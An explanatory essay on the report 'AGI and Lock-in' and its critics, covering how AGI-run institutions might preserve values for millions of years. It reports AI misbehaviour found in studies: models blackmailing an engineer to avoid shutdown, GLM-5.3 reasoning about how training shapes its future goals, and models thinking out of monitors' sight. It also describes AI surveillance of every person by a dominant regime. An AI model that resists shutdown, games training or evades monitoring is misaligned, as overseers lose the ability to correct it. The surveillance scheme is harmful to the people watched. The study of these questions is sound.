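# "AGI and Lock-in": how AGI could make institutions and values permanent

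## What the report claims and what it means by lock-in

*AGI and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, examines how long a civilisation could keep its institutions and values unchanged. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do the whole range of work people do. *AGI and Lock-In* argues that AGI would make it technically possible to preserve almost any set of values exactly, and to build institutions that pursue those values for millions, perhaps trillions, of years. It uses "lock-in" to mean an event that settles some important, previously open feature of the long-run future.

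The question matters most to longtermists, who think that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a common objection to their view, that the effects of anything people do now, except human extinction, will eventually "wash out". This objection is much weaker if values and institutions can become permanent.

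### Origins

Riedel, a physicist, began the work as a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation where he then worked. Finnveden told the newsletter Future Matters in early 2023 that Riedel had about 50 pages of notes, written partly with input from Shulman. Riedel put *Value lock-in notes* on his website in July 2021. MacAskill was writing his book *What We Owe the Future* at the time and wanted a finished text to cite. Riedel had no time to finish the report, so he and Shulman looked for someone to write a public version.

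Finnveden became lead author and did most of the work as a research scholar at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Shulman contributed many of the ideas, and both he and Riedel commented on several drafts. The report came out on the Effective Altruism Forum on 29 October 2022, with a six-page summary and a main document of about forty pages. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) is a later web edition of the full text.

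"AGI and Lock-in" filled a gap that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, had pointed out. In a series of essays, he had argued that this could be the most important century in human history because it may bring advanced AI that transforms the world. Part of his case was that societies might then stay fixed for billions of years. In *Weak point in "most important century"*, he conceded that his treatment of this part was "pretty hand-wavy". There was no in-depth technical report to support it, and he could link only to Riedel's informal notes. He did not think the whole series depended on lock-in. Even without it, he wrote, this century would be the last chance to shape the transition from a world run by humans to one run by something very unlike them.

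### Five pictures of the long-run future

Finnveden and colleagues start from five things that a person might believe about the next million years and beyond:

- **A.** Humanity will almost certainly go extinct within a million years.
- **B.** Darwinian pressure will spread intelligent life through the stars and rapidly push it towards maximal reproductive fitness.
- **C.** Moral reflection will reliably lead intelligent life to some particular higher goal, such as the happiness of all creatures.
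- **D.** The choices of intelligent life are so uncertain that at no point will anyone be able to predict the following thousand years of them.
- **E.** It is possible to stabilise many features of society for millions or trillions of years, and to stabilise them in many different shapes, so the long-run outcome depends on what happens early on.

The ending is already certain if A, B or C is right, and never becomes certain if D is right. "AGI and Lock-in" defends E, on the grounds that long-lived institutions are feasible. If a sufficiently powerful group could keep an institution going for the sake of a religion, democracy or almost anything else, then neither evolution nor reflection forces civilisation to one ending.

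E is a weaker claim than it first looks, because it could be possible to stabilise society in many shapes even if one shape were by far the most likely. "AGI and Lock-in" accepts that a person could reasonably argue that the end-points in A, B or C are probable, but it treats D as unlikely and gives a short probabilistic argument against it. If a society has some fixed chance each year of entering a stable state that it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one over a long enough period. For example, if the yearly chance is one in 100,000, the chance of still being outside any stable state after a million years is about one in 22,000.

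The weak premise is the fixed yearly chance, since a society might learn to reduce it towards zero. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that if stable states which now look fairly likely became permanently very unlikely, this would suggest that some stabilisation had already happened. Karnofsky's classification of possible futures supports this. One of his categories, "true dynamism", looks much like D, but he suggests that people might have to preserve it deliberately, with specific measures to prevent both lock-in and a future decided by unrestrained competition.

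### The three claims

The case for E consists of three claims, all of which assume that AGI is available.

1. People will be able to store detailed and subtle descriptions of values and goals, and to keep them far into the future with no loss of information.
2. Given sufficient investment, it will be feasible to develop AGI-based institutions that, with high probability, pursue any such values competently and faithfully. They will do so until something external stops them, or until the values themselves imply that they should stop.
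3. If most of the world's economic and military powers, by a large majority, agreed to create such an institution and equipped it to fight off external threats, it could go on pursuing its agenda for millions of years at the least, and perhaps for trillions.

An AGI-based institution is one in which AI systems, rather than people, do all the tasks it needs to survive. Such an institution could have very different kinds of values. The report's examples include making civilisation's decisions democratically, enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction, maintaining reverence for a particular religion, and always doing what a particular group of humans would have wanted.

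Each claim requires more than the one before. The first requires only AGI and digital storage that detects and repairs its own errors. The second also requires money, effort, and a way to give AI systems the intended goals and keep those goals from drifting. The third adds an unprecedented agreement among most of the world's powers to create and arm an institution. Finnveden told Future Matters that he thought the third claim basically followed from the first two. That is true of the technology, but the agreement is a separate assumption that the first two claims do not make likely.

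"AGI and Lock-in" defines AGI as AI good enough that, for any given person, someone could build a system that equals or beats that person at every task, in both quality and cost. In the interview, Finnveden narrowed this to all *relevant* tasks, so that it would not matter if humans stayed ahead at some odd skill. The report does not assume superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Finnveden expects the first AI that meets the definition to be well above human level at most tasks, but the authors reason about roughly human-level systems because people understand that level better and it is enough for the arguments.

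"AGI and Lock-in" considers technology that well-resourced actors could reasonably be expected to produce if they wanted stability and paid for it. It does not claim that stable institutions would be feasible as soon as AGI arrives, since AI with the right stabilising properties might take longer to develop. However, AI that is well below human level in some areas could turn out to be enough to make institutions stable.

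The second claim relies on alignment, which means making an AI system competently pursue the goal its makers intended. An aligned system may still fail by accident, but it does not act against that goal. "AGI and Lock-in" says that nobody has a solution yet, and that humanity currently knows less about predicting and controlling advanced AI than about predicting and controlling people. It also says that enough time and effort would probably produce an adequate solution.

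Finnveden gave Future Matters two reasons why lock-in needs an easier form of alignment than the one researchers usually worry about. First, aligned systems normally have to be about as efficient as misaligned ones, or rivals will overpower them, but in the lock-in case the world is, for a time, coordinated enough that no misaligned rivals exist. Second, humans should be able to follow what a roughly human-level system is doing, which makes it easier to correct. If alignment fails altogether, according to "AGI and Lock-in", misaligned AI systems are more likely to end up ruling the world than ordinary human history is to carry on.

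### Feasibility, likelihood and desirability

All three claims are about what could be done. "AGI and Lock-in" only briefly discusses how likely anyone is to do it and whether anyone should. Several of the first objections did not distinguish between what is possible, what is likely and what is desirable.

The philosopher Michael Plant commented on the forum post that warning about lock-in supposes people can align AI, which seemed to him in tension with the view of many AI pessimists that alignment will fail. Finnveden replied that the pessimists mostly accept the feasibility claim. He quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the most pessimistic, who had written that people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future. Yudkowsky fears that nobody has the textbook and that the first serious attempt has to work. Someone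 can hold that view and still accept all three claims.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer, made a better objection. He had first asked how a civilisation could protect its locked-in values from an argument that was convincing but wrong. Riedel answered that "AGI and Lock-in" argues for technological feasibility and mostly not for likelihood or desirability. Dai was not sure it made sense to discuss feasibility apart from the expected loss of value. If the only workable method of lock-in destroyed 99 per cent of the universe's potential value, he replied, that would be more important to know than that the method works. In the same comment he allowed that he might be unfair, since it was already clear to him, but perhaps not to others, that lock-in was feasible if extreme losses were accepted. His objection holds for anyone deciding what to do, but feasibility is still worth establishing for a reader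 who believes D, that permanence is impossible no matter what is sacrificed for it.

"AGI and Lock-in" also does not claim that the future is necessarily very open as seen from today. Almost nobody may want to build an ultra-stable institution whose goal they could not later change, or most people may come to similar conclusions after enough thought. Nor does the report claim that stability must take great effort. Values might settle by default in a world that had invented all the major technologies, where people no longer died of old age and anyone could easily align AI with any goal, provided that AI systems were equally effective whatever their final goals. MacAskill has since addressed the likelihood of lock-in directly in his Forethought essay, where he estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly from causes other than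 extinction or a takeover by AI.

### Stability and lock-in

The summary that most people read does not use the word "lock-in". The definitions are in the main document, and the Forethought edition gives them in full. The first is that an institution, or any other feature of the world, is very stable if it has a very high probability of persisting for a very long time.

"AGI and Lock-in" defines the relevant probability as the prediction that a "hyper-informed observer" would make after watching the histories of millions of civilisations similar to ours. This is a middle course between a purely subjective probability, which would make lock-in a matter of opinion, and a fully objective one, which is hard to make sense of. The observer would still treat some processes as random because they are in effect unpredictable, like the weather or the exact DNA of people not yet born. The definition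 therefore allows for two layers of uncertainty, the observer's and our own about what the observer would predict. Suppose the observer would give an institution either a 99 per cent chance of lasting a million years or almost no chance, and people today cannot tell which. They can then say that the institution is 50 per cent likely to be very stable, which is different from saying that every institution of its kind has an even chance of surviving.

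One reader on the forum asked whether the definition of lock-in assumes a clean separation between predictable and unpredictable processes. Finnveden answered by describing a graph that plots an observer's ability to predict important events against its computing power and the number of civilisations it has seen. The curve climbs quickly at first and then levels off, because chaos in the weather or in human genes affects history and limits what even enormous knowledge can predict. He said he would not be shocked if this was "roughly right". If it proved wildly wrong, he would reconsider which definition was most convenient, but he did not think this would much affect the main claims. The definition does seem to need only that the curve flattens somewhere, so a blurred border between the predictable and the random would matter little.

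Lock-in is a large drop in this kind of uncertainty. A feature of the long-run future is locked in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out and there is much less afterwards, with far fewer outcomes keeping a non-trivial probability. Finnveden put it more loosely in his interview with Future Matters, as "predictable stability". That version leaves out the earlier uncertainty, so it also covers stable things that were never in doubt and that no event locked in.

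Global value lock-in applies the same idea to the values of those who hold power. Before the event, powerful actors might end up adopting many different values. After it, they all hold values from a much smaller set, and there is very little chance that they, or anyone who later holds power in the same civilisation, will adopt values from outside that set. The lock-in is permanent if it lasts until the civilisation ends. "AGI and Lock-in" also counts cases that end sooner, as long as they last at least millions of years and substantially affect how valuable the future is. For example, a civilisation might keep its values for a billion years, until it meets aliens.

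"AGI and Lock-in" gives human extinction as its first example of a lock-in event, but whether extinction counts as lock-in depends on which feature one has in mind. Extinction settles whether there will be humans, but it may not settle whether there will be civilisation. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build one if most other mammals survived. Extinction is also an awkward fit for *global value* lock-in, because no powerful humans are left to hold any values.

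In another example, many independent groups send waves of colonists into space in different directions, until coordination across the whole civilisation becomes permanently infeasible. This settles an important question, because no common government or agreement will ever cover everyone. It is lock-in without value lock-in, since each colony can keep changing its values for as long as it likes.

The hardest case is a society that has thought about its values for so long that it is unlikely to change its mind, although it remains open to doing so. The definition counts this as lock-in, just as it counts a rash decision to impose one person's current best guess for ever. "AGI and Lock-in" lists this as a drawback of its definition. Finnveden went further in the interview, saying that the definition was "very much not up to the task of separating good futures from bad ones". He would like finer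 categories of stability for that purpose.

An older definition by the philosopher Toby Ord seems to handle this case better. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord describes lock-in as the point at which key aspects of a civilisation's future become "almost impossible to change". By that definition the thoughtful society is not locked in, because it could change. "AGI and Lock-in" rejects the definition because it depends on saying which entities are able to make a change, and with AI that is often unclear. Suppose an AI system commands a world's armed forces, and its makers gave it a lasting wish to uphold some ban. In one sense the system could lift the ban tomorrow, but in practice it never will, and nobody else can. Finnveden sees little point in sharply distinguishing between being unable to change something and having a built-in preference against changing it. He is surely right when the aim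 is to predict the future. But the paper's definition drops a distinction many people care about morally, and anyone who uses it has to bring that distinction back by other means.

MacAskill prefers the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* to Ord's kind of definition, and calls it the best he knows of. He writes that in some of the central cases of lock-in, the people in power could change their views and alter society but won't. He also objects to defining lock-in as the mere persistence of some state, because a society could be confined to a cycle of booms and busts, or its course could be set by which country came to dominate the world, even if its form of government later changed a great deal.

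Even so, he prefers to speak of "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily have gone otherwise, that last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and that predictably change the expected value of the future. There is no exact point at which uncertainty becomes "notable" or a reduction in it becomes "significant", so there is no clear boundary between lock-in and weaker kinds of influence. "AGI and Lock-in" had come close to saying this. It describes a group that makes its society a little more stable each decade and grows surer of its values over hundreds of years, with no sharp moment at which lock-in happens.

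### How confident the authors are

"AGI and Lock-in" presents some parts of its argument more confidently than others. It says that preserving values and defending a dominant institution "seem solid", but that aligning AI systems and keeping them aligned is somewhat less certain. Its authors know of no credible objection to complete stability in particular, but they admit that they have no argument that identifies and excludes every possible source of drift.

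The authors are also less confident about longer periods. They are most confident about millions of years on Earth, because a civilisation could stay stable that long while stagnating completely, and one willing to give up growth and new technology can avoid changes in its values fairly easily. To last billions or trillions of years, it would have to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable, which takes technological progress. Physics might also hold surprises, since people have studied the universe scientifically for only a few hundred years. The authors think an encounter with aliens is the most likely thing to disrupt an otherwise stable civilisation. Setting that aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, and that the arguments fairly robustly support a probability of at least 20 per cent. Both estimates concern whether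 such a society is possible, and the authors give no probability that anyone will build one.

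## Whether values could be stored and followed without change

Preserving a detailed set of values without loss is mostly an engineering problem with known solutions. Getting AI systems to act on those values faithfully is harder, because the systems have to keep learning about a changing world while their goals stay the same.

### Storing values

Before writing existed, people could pass on their values only by teaching the next generation, and something changed each time. Writing fixed the words, but a text contains only what its authors thought to put down. The Forethought edition gives the example of the Bible, whose authors have far more influence today than people who lived before writing. Yet nobody can find out what those authors would have thought about moral problems that later technology created.

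A preserved mind could answer such questions. One method would be whole-brain emulation, a computer simulation of a person's brain detailed enough to think as that person does. Later generations could ask a founder's emulation about a case nobody had foreseen. Finnveden and colleagues think emulation may come soon after AGI, but they do not rely on it. An institution could instead train an AI system as its interpreter. The system would discuss edge cases with the founders at length, learn the institution's purpose, and keep extensive data about the founders to predict their views. It could then judge, for example, whether a new way of voting still counts as democracy.

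This would not work for all values. Some values are opposed to lock-in itself, and others call for ways of making decisions that cannot stay stable for long.

A mind stored on a computer is a long string of bits, and hardware occasionally flips one. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and use the value that most of them have for each bit. If errors in the copies are independent, the chance that most copies are wrong falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. For long strings, more efficient error-correcting codes need only a small constant factor of extra storage.

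Computation needs more care, because one early mistake can spoil every later step. A computer can guard against this by running each step on several pieces of hardware and passing on the most common result. With *k* pieces of hardware per step, the chance of a wrong majority shrinks roughly as e^(−*ck*), where *c* depends on how reliable the hardware is. A computation of *w* steps then has about *w* · e^(−*ck*) expected failures. To hold that number constant, *k* must grow in proportion to log *w*, so the total number of operations rises from *w* to about *w* log *w*. This overhead is modest, since squaring the length of a computation only doubles the hardware needed for each step.

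These methods assume that the information is discrete, as it is in almost all present AI systems, and that faults are independent. The second assumption fails if, for example, a meteor hits a data centre and destroys every copy inside it, so an institution would keep copies at distant sites and replace any that it lost. Accidents on that scale are easier to notice than a single flipped bit.

The economist Philip Trammell commented under the forum post that for any fixed amount of redundancy, there is some period long enough for the data to be lost. He asked how much longer redundancy would have to make a petabyte (a million gigabytes) of data to keep the chance of any error in a billion years below one per cent. Finnveden started from an error rate for ordinary computer memory of about 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ per bit per day. He assumed that the computer stores several copies of each bit and resets them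 all to the majority value once a day. A bit is lost only if most of its copies flip on the same day. With three copies, the daily chance of losing a bit is about 3 × (1.5 × 10⁻¹¹)², and a billion years has 365 billion days.

| Copies of each bit | Chance that a given bit survives a billion years | Result for a petabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | Nearly every bit flips at least once |
| 3 | All but about 2 in 10 billion | On the order of a million errors |
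| 5 | All but about 1 in 10²⁰ | 99.99% chance of no error at all |

Finnveden then allowed for accidents that wipe out a whole site's data. Suppose each site has a 0.1 per cent chance of losing its data on any given day, and the institution replaces the data within a day. With five sites, the chance that at least one always has the data for a billion years is about 99.96 per cent. Keeping five copies of each bit at each of five sites takes 25 times the original storage. By the same arithmetic, a trillion years would take seven copies at each of six sites, or 42 times the original storage, so a period a thousand times longer needs less than twice as much storage.

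The calculation assumes a working civilisation that supplies electricity and replaces old hardware. Error-correcting codes could not stop a hard disk left in a vault from eventually losing its magnetism.

Trammell also worried that a civilisation that used 96 per cent of its storage for redundancy might lose out to less careful rivals. Even one without rivals might accept some risk of drift in return for ten times as much usable storage. Finnveden agreed that protecting every bit this way would be a serious handicap, but thought that only a few crucial files would need it, such as the minds of a few decision-makers. He also expected a civilisation without rivals to have enough resources for the redundancy, though he allowed that one that cared little about the distant future might not bother. His first answer seems sufficient, because using 25 times as much storage for a tiny part of the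 data would add little to the total.

### Giving AI systems the right goals

Storing values perfectly is of little use if the AI systems that run the institution pursue other goals. Finnveden and colleagues expect an aligned system to pursue its goal at least as well as an exceptionally competent and motivated person would. Its failures would be accidents, and an institution with widespread backups could survive almost any accident. A system deliberately trying to bring the institution down would be a much greater threat.

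Emulations of loyal people would carry over human goals in great detail, but also human problems. For example, each copy might want its own happiness, and the copies could come into conflict. "AGI and Lock-in" therefore concentrates on newly designed AI.

"AGI and Lock-in" argues that lock-in needs only an easier form of alignment, for three reasons. First, AI at about the human level is enough. Second, the systems would have no unaligned rivals, so engineers could use very inefficient methods, such as spending years studying a single system before they trusted it. Third, the system's values need only be close to the founders' values. A group might prefer an AI that mostly shares its values to a long series of human generations that each pass them on imperfectly. A system that enforces a weapons ban could differ from its makers on unusual cases as long as it stopped every flagrant violation.

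Until the institution is dominant or the major powers have agreed to hold back, developers have to compete, so engineers could not rely on inefficient methods. "AGI and Lock-in" accepts that if AGI spreads before anyone has solved alignment, there may be no time to solve it afterwards. Settling for approximate values also has a drawback, because the institution would preserve any early mistake about the founders' values as faithfully as everything else.

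Michael Plant objected that the report's remedy for drift amounts to turning the AGI off and on again, which pessimists about alignment say will not work. But the pessimists are mainly thinking of a misaligned system that is more capable than its makers and resists them. Finnveden and colleagues are thinking of roughly human-level systems that were aligned to begin with, in an institution that has no rivals. Restarting could work on those systems even if it fails in the case the pessimists describe.

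### Why goals drift

People's values change when they are hungry, grow older, face pressure from others, or hear new arguments. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that these tendencies probably helped our ancestors to reproduce. Developers who understood how training shapes an AI system's goals could leave most of these tendencies out of the system.

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but a program that runs correctly can still change its own goals as it learns. Learning is also hard to leave out. An AI system that enforces a weapons ban, for example, has to learn about new technology, which may change its concept of a weapon and therefore the meaning of the ban. Human values seem to be spread across many habits, intuitions and patterns of thought. If the values of AI systems are too, it is hard to be sure that new experience will never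 change them.

Jim Buhler, another commenter, asked about the opposite case, in which an AI system's goals are cleanly separate from the rest of its thinking. He suggested that lock-in would then be the default and that no special institution would be needed to keep values stable. Finnveden agreed that this would make most of his discussion of drift irrelevant, because protecting the file that contained the values would be enough. He had mostly imagined systems without this clean separation while writing. A separate file might not remove the whole problem, though, since the system would still have to work out what the words in the file meant in a changed world.

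### How an institution could prevent drift

The main proposal is for the institution to start a fresh copy of the stored mind, which would not have drifted, whenever a new or important question came up. It would tell the copy only what it needed to know. Because the explanation could influence the answer, the institution would start several copies, present the evidence to them in different orders, and let them discuss the result. Some copies could also advise on how to brief the others.

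Finnveden and colleagues describe three warning signs that could help distinguish drift from a reasonable response to new facts. First, a system's wishes may plainly contradict the values it started with. Second, a less informed copy of the system may hear an accurate summary of the system's plans and be confident that they break a rule it never wanted broken. Third, the verdict may depend on something that should not matter, such as the order of the arguments. The second sign can be misleading, because a short summary can make a good decision sound terrible.

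Everyday work would need less demanding methods. The institution could frequently reset the systems that did routine jobs to a state it had already tested. It could not do this with systems that did research or engineering, because those jobs take long experience. Copies that had spent much less time on the subject could supervise these systems and approve each new design. They could stop a catastrophic decision even though they might not understand every decision.

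"AGI and Lock-in" also tentatively proposes keeping the interpretation of a complex goal in one place. The other systems would not each need to understand the goal perfectly, as long as they wanted to do what the central interpreters decided and asked when they were unsure. This is easier to check, and it stops distant parts of the institution from developing slightly different values and fighting over them. To avoid relying on a single interpreter, the institution could use several and have them settle their disagreements before giving an answer.

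Majority voting among AI systems deals with random drift, because if a few systems change by chance, the rest can outvote them. Voting works poorly when there are countless possible plans, but a few systems could propose plans and a majority could decide whether each was safe.

Testing would show how a system behaved in simulated situations, especially rare and dangerous ones. "AGI and Lock-in" argues that testers at least as capable as the system could notice any clue that gave the test away, and so could keep the system unsure whether it was being tested. Some situations would still be too long or complicated to simulate. In those cases, the institution would have to supervise the system or examine its internal workings.

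In 2022, researchers understood only small parts of neural networks in detail, but Finnveden and colleagues expected AI to take over this research. In a rough estimate using numbers they admitted were invented, they supposed that a human-level system could understand 50,000 parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, in 50 days. The cost of a system analysing all its own parameters would then be within about a factor of a hundred of its training cost. They thought it more likely than not that a patient institution could eventually build highly transparent AGI.

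If all this failed, an institution could keep its systems away from whatever made them change. It could train weak AI systems to recognise and block troublesome arguments, or stop all philosophical inquiry. It could also halt technological and social change, so that it never had to apply its values to a new situation. That would remove most of the need to learn, but it might prevent the institution from leaving Earth.

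Given these options, "AGI and Lock-in" concludes it is more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any unwanted internal drift.

### Errors that every copy shares

Majority voting corrects errors in bits because faults in different pieces of hardware are independent. Errors by copies of the same mind are not independent, because if the copies share a weakness, they may all make the same mistake. A vote will then confirm the mistake instead of correcting it.

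Wei Dai's main example is an imagined civilisation that has locked in hedonistic utilitarianism, the view that only pleasure and suffering matter. One of its AI systems finds a seemingly convincing argument that a new way of arranging matter would produce twice as much pleasure from the same resources. The argument is wrong, but everyone accepts it because of a widespread flaw in their reasoning. The civilisation then devotes itself to something it never meant to value.

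Locking in one exact design might not help, because the original design might already be poor, or a different bad argument might persuade the civilisation to pursue it disastrously. Dai hopes that people will one day understand correct reasoning well enough to build AI without such flaws, but he said he did not know how to argue that this is feasible.

Finnveden broadly agreed. He replied that if a civilisation keeps thinking about its values, it is an open question how reliable its thinking will be. It could repeat its reasoning under many conditions and have many people and AI systems review each argument. His best guess was that a competent and open-minded civilisation would usually get things right eventually. He was more pessimistic about a civilisation strongly attached to its existing views, which seems the most likely kind to want lock-in.

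Dai also doubted that anyone could build a filter that reliably blocked bad arguments. Finnveden suggested an "unreasonably conservative" approach in which most AI systems would do narrow jobs, a few would work on technology, and none would do anything resembling ethics or philosophy. He added that this seemed like a bad idea. Dai questioned whether work on technology could be kept separate from philosophy, because new technology often raises philosophical questions, such as how to use it safely.

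I think this is the most important objection to the second claim. It does not show that lock-in is impossible, since a civilisation could still give up both philosophy and new technology. But it means that reliable lock-in would require much greater sacrifices, which supports Dai's view that the size of those sacrifices matters more than whether lock-in is feasible.

### Decay and convergence

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), the economist Robin Hanson argued against the idea that immortal AI would have permanent values. He wrote that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive any of their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die either, but people keep changing it and it "consistently rots". He also saw good reason to doubt that AGI would keep its values in a separate, protected module.

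Hanson's examples, from his review of MacAskill's book, show that immortality is not enough for stability. Finnveden and colleagues do not claim that it is, which is why they propose so many remedies for drift. Firms and nations also depend on people who have their own goals and who eventually leave or die, whereas an AGI-based institution could keep restoring the same staff. The comparison with software is more troubling, because old programs usually fail when the systems around them change, even though the programs themselves are intact. An institution would likewise have to choose between updating its AI systems, which risks drift, and keeping the world around them from changing.

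Careful reflection might also lead very different institutions to similar values. "AGI and Lock-in" mentions two ways this could happen. There may be moral facts that any sufficiently thoughtful institution would discover, or institutions might conclude that they should cooperate with similar reasoners in distant parts of the universe, and adjust their behaviour to suit those reasoners' values as well as their own. Finnveden and colleagues concede that, in either case, institutions devoted to philosophy could not be stable in many different forms. Only institutions that refused to pursue certain questions could keep whatever values they started with.

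### Evidence from the AI systems of 2026

Finnveden and colleagues' claim is about what a wealthy institution could build with plenty of time. Faults in today's systems therefore cannot refute it, but they do show which parts of the plan are difficult.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, studied how to stop Anthropic's Claude models from misbehaving in fictional dilemmas, such as a chance to blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. They first trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in situations that closely resembled the test. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the good behaviour, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

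A much smaller set of conversations, in which the AI advised users who faced ethical dilemmas, worked equally well. The model trained on these conversations also did better on a broader assessment of its behaviour. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained on imitations of the test and almost never blackmailed anyone in it, but it misbehaved in very different situations far more often than later models did. These results are encouraging for anyone who wants to give AI a goal that carries over to new cases, but they are also a warning for institutions that rely on testing, because training a system to pass a test can hide a problem that remains in other situations.

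Researchers are also getting better at reading the internals of AI systems. Earlier researchers often found individual neurons, the small units that make up a neural network, too muddled to interpret. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts were spread over many neurons, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

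In a companion piece, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared the neurons of models before and after extra training, which helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. An institution might compare an experienced system with its original in a similar way. Most of the methods they tested for making a model forget dangerous knowledge seemed to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An institution that wanted its systems to forget a disturbing argument would do better to restore an earlier copy.

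Researchers can read some neurons but are still far from reading a whole mind. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from its long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks, towards work that could improve safety within about 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, so supervisors who read only a model's words may miss more. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that several properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. This makes it less safe to assume that testers can keep a system unsure whether it is being tested.

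*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally considers, without being prompted, whether training will make future models more likely to repeat its present actions. Højmark and Newman think this habit most likely developed as the model tried to work out how to earn rewards during training. In their examples, the model seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Such a habit could make good values more stable, but a system with bad values could use the same reasoning to behave well during training and keep those values afterwards.

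## Whether an institution could keep its power indefinitely

An institution whose AI systems stay loyal to its values could still lose power to an enemy, a revolt or a disaster. Every past empire and republic changed or fell within a tiny fraction of a million years, which is good reason to expect the same of future institutions. In his Forethought essay, MacAskill considers the objection that the future will be just as changeable as the past. He replies that a roulette ball also moves unpredictably until it settles into a slot. The comparison shows only that change can stop. Whether it will stop depends on whether the causes of past change will last.

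### Why past regimes fell

Finnveden and colleagues discuss four causes of instability. They aim only to show that the past is weak evidence about a world with AGI, and do not claim that the list is complete.

Foreign intervention is one way institutions lose power. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years, when Germany lost the Second World War. The Aztec empire lasted about a century before Spanish conquistadors and their native allies invaded it. Outsiders can also unsettle a state without invading. Japan almost completely suppressed guns while it was isolated, but took them up again after an American fleet arrived in 1853. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because people in freer societies were obviously richer and happier. A world government would have no outsiders, at least on Earth. None has existed so far, but this is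 weak evidence that none will, because technology has only recently made one feasible.

Rulers also grow old and die, and their successors may want something different. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But the researcher Anders Sandberg estimated that ending ageing would add only about four years to the average dictator's rule. Both could be right, because most dictators may lose power before old age can remove them, while a regime that lasts until its leader's death may then change course. If so, curing ageing alone would do little to prolong most regimes.

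MacAskill imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and putting a copy in every post in the Politburo, the police and the army. Because AI systems would not age, such a regime would have no succession problem, and nobody inside it would be likely to stage a coup.

New technology can favour new values. Farming led larger groups to live close together, which favoured hierarchy over equality, and the printing press helped Protestantism to spread. This process would end once a civilisation had invented every major technology. Finnveden and colleagues think it could end sooner, because a technology that favours some values over others matters only when rival groups are fairly evenly matched, and would not let a powerless group overtake one that already controlled almost everything.

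"AGI and Lock-in" describes a case in which an institution's aims could conflict. The institution might want to keep power, obey its people and avoid influencing their beliefs. If a new technology made the people want a different government, the institution would have to give up one of those aims.

The last cause is rebellion. In many coups, the army or the security forces either take part or stand aside. Loyal AI systems in those jobs would do neither. Everyone else would then have to defeat the institution by force, which would be hopeless if the institution were strong enough.

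Apart from ageing, these causes mostly disappear only once a single power dominates the world. The reply to the historical objection is therefore strong for an institution that already dominates, but it gives no reason to think that an institution could reach that position.

### Natural disasters

Finnveden and colleagues use Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of destroying humanity or causing a collapse from which it never recovers. If that risk stayed the same for a million years, or 10,000 centuries, the chance of surviving the whole period would be (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance, a civilisation would have to reduce the risk to about one in a million per century.

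The claim about millions of years therefore depends on an AI civilisation being roughly a hundred times sturdier than humanity. There are several reasons to think it could be. Diseases would not infect computers, and if an institution spread its backups and supplies over the Earth, only a global disaster could destroy it. Asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten all of humanity mainly because the dust they throw up could block sunlight for years and kill crops, but AI systems could keep running on nuclear power or stored energy. A very large asteroid could melt the Earth's surface, but such impacts are much rarer, and better technology would probably make it possible to deflect asteroids.

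These arguments are persuasive about dust and disease. But an AI civilisation would also depend on power stations and chip factories, which humans have lived without for most of their history. It would need enough spare equipment to rebuild its industry after a disaster, as well as backups of its data.

To last for billions of years, an institution would have to leave Earth. Complex life will probably die out in one to two billion years as the Sun changes, and the Sun will probably swallow the planet in seven to eight billion. Spreading to a few nearby solar systems would be enough for the institution to survive, and messages between them would take only years. If it spread much further, its distant parts could no longer consult each other, but they could all start with the same values and a fixed procedure for settling any differences when they met.

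### Opponents

Finnveden and colleagues call an institution "dominant" if it has uncontested military and economic power, can produce any number of reliably loyal AI systems, and tries to keep its power for as long as possible. Because AI systems would do all its essential work, a strike could not bring it down. Its opponents would instead have to take some harmful action, which the institution could watch for.

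In the extreme case, a separate AI system would watch each person constantly. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent eight of Nvidia's A100 chips, which together could probably do at least as many calculations per second as a human brain. Renting that many chips around the clock for each of 8 billion people would cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times world economic output in 2022. But the price of computation has historically fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade. If that continued for a decade, the annual cost would fall to between about $2 trillion and $117 trillion.

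This arithmetic is only illustrative. It leaves out cameras and robots, and it assumes that software as capable as a person could run on that hardware.

The number of chips matters as well as their price. In 2022 there were only enough to run a few million systems of this size, but supply has grown quickly since then. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026), Li reported for the research group Epoch AI that computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold in a year and capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold.

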